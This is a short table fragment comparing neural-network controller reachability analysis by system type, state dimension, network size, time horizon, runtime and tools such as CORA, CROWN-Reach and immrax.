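| Linear with uncertain matrices | up to 12 | up to about 100 neurons | about 10 steps | hours | One SDP per face and extreme pair of matrices |
| Nonlinear, discrete time | up to 6 | up to a few hundred neurons | up to 50 steps | minutes to hours | CORA or OvertPoly |
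| Nonlinear, continuous time, sampled controller | up to 12 | up to about 500 neurons | up to 50 steps | seconds to an hour | CORA, CROWN-Reach or JuliaReach |
| Nonlinear, continuous time, continuous feedback | up to 6 | up to a few hundred neurons | a few seconds of motion | under a minute | immrax |
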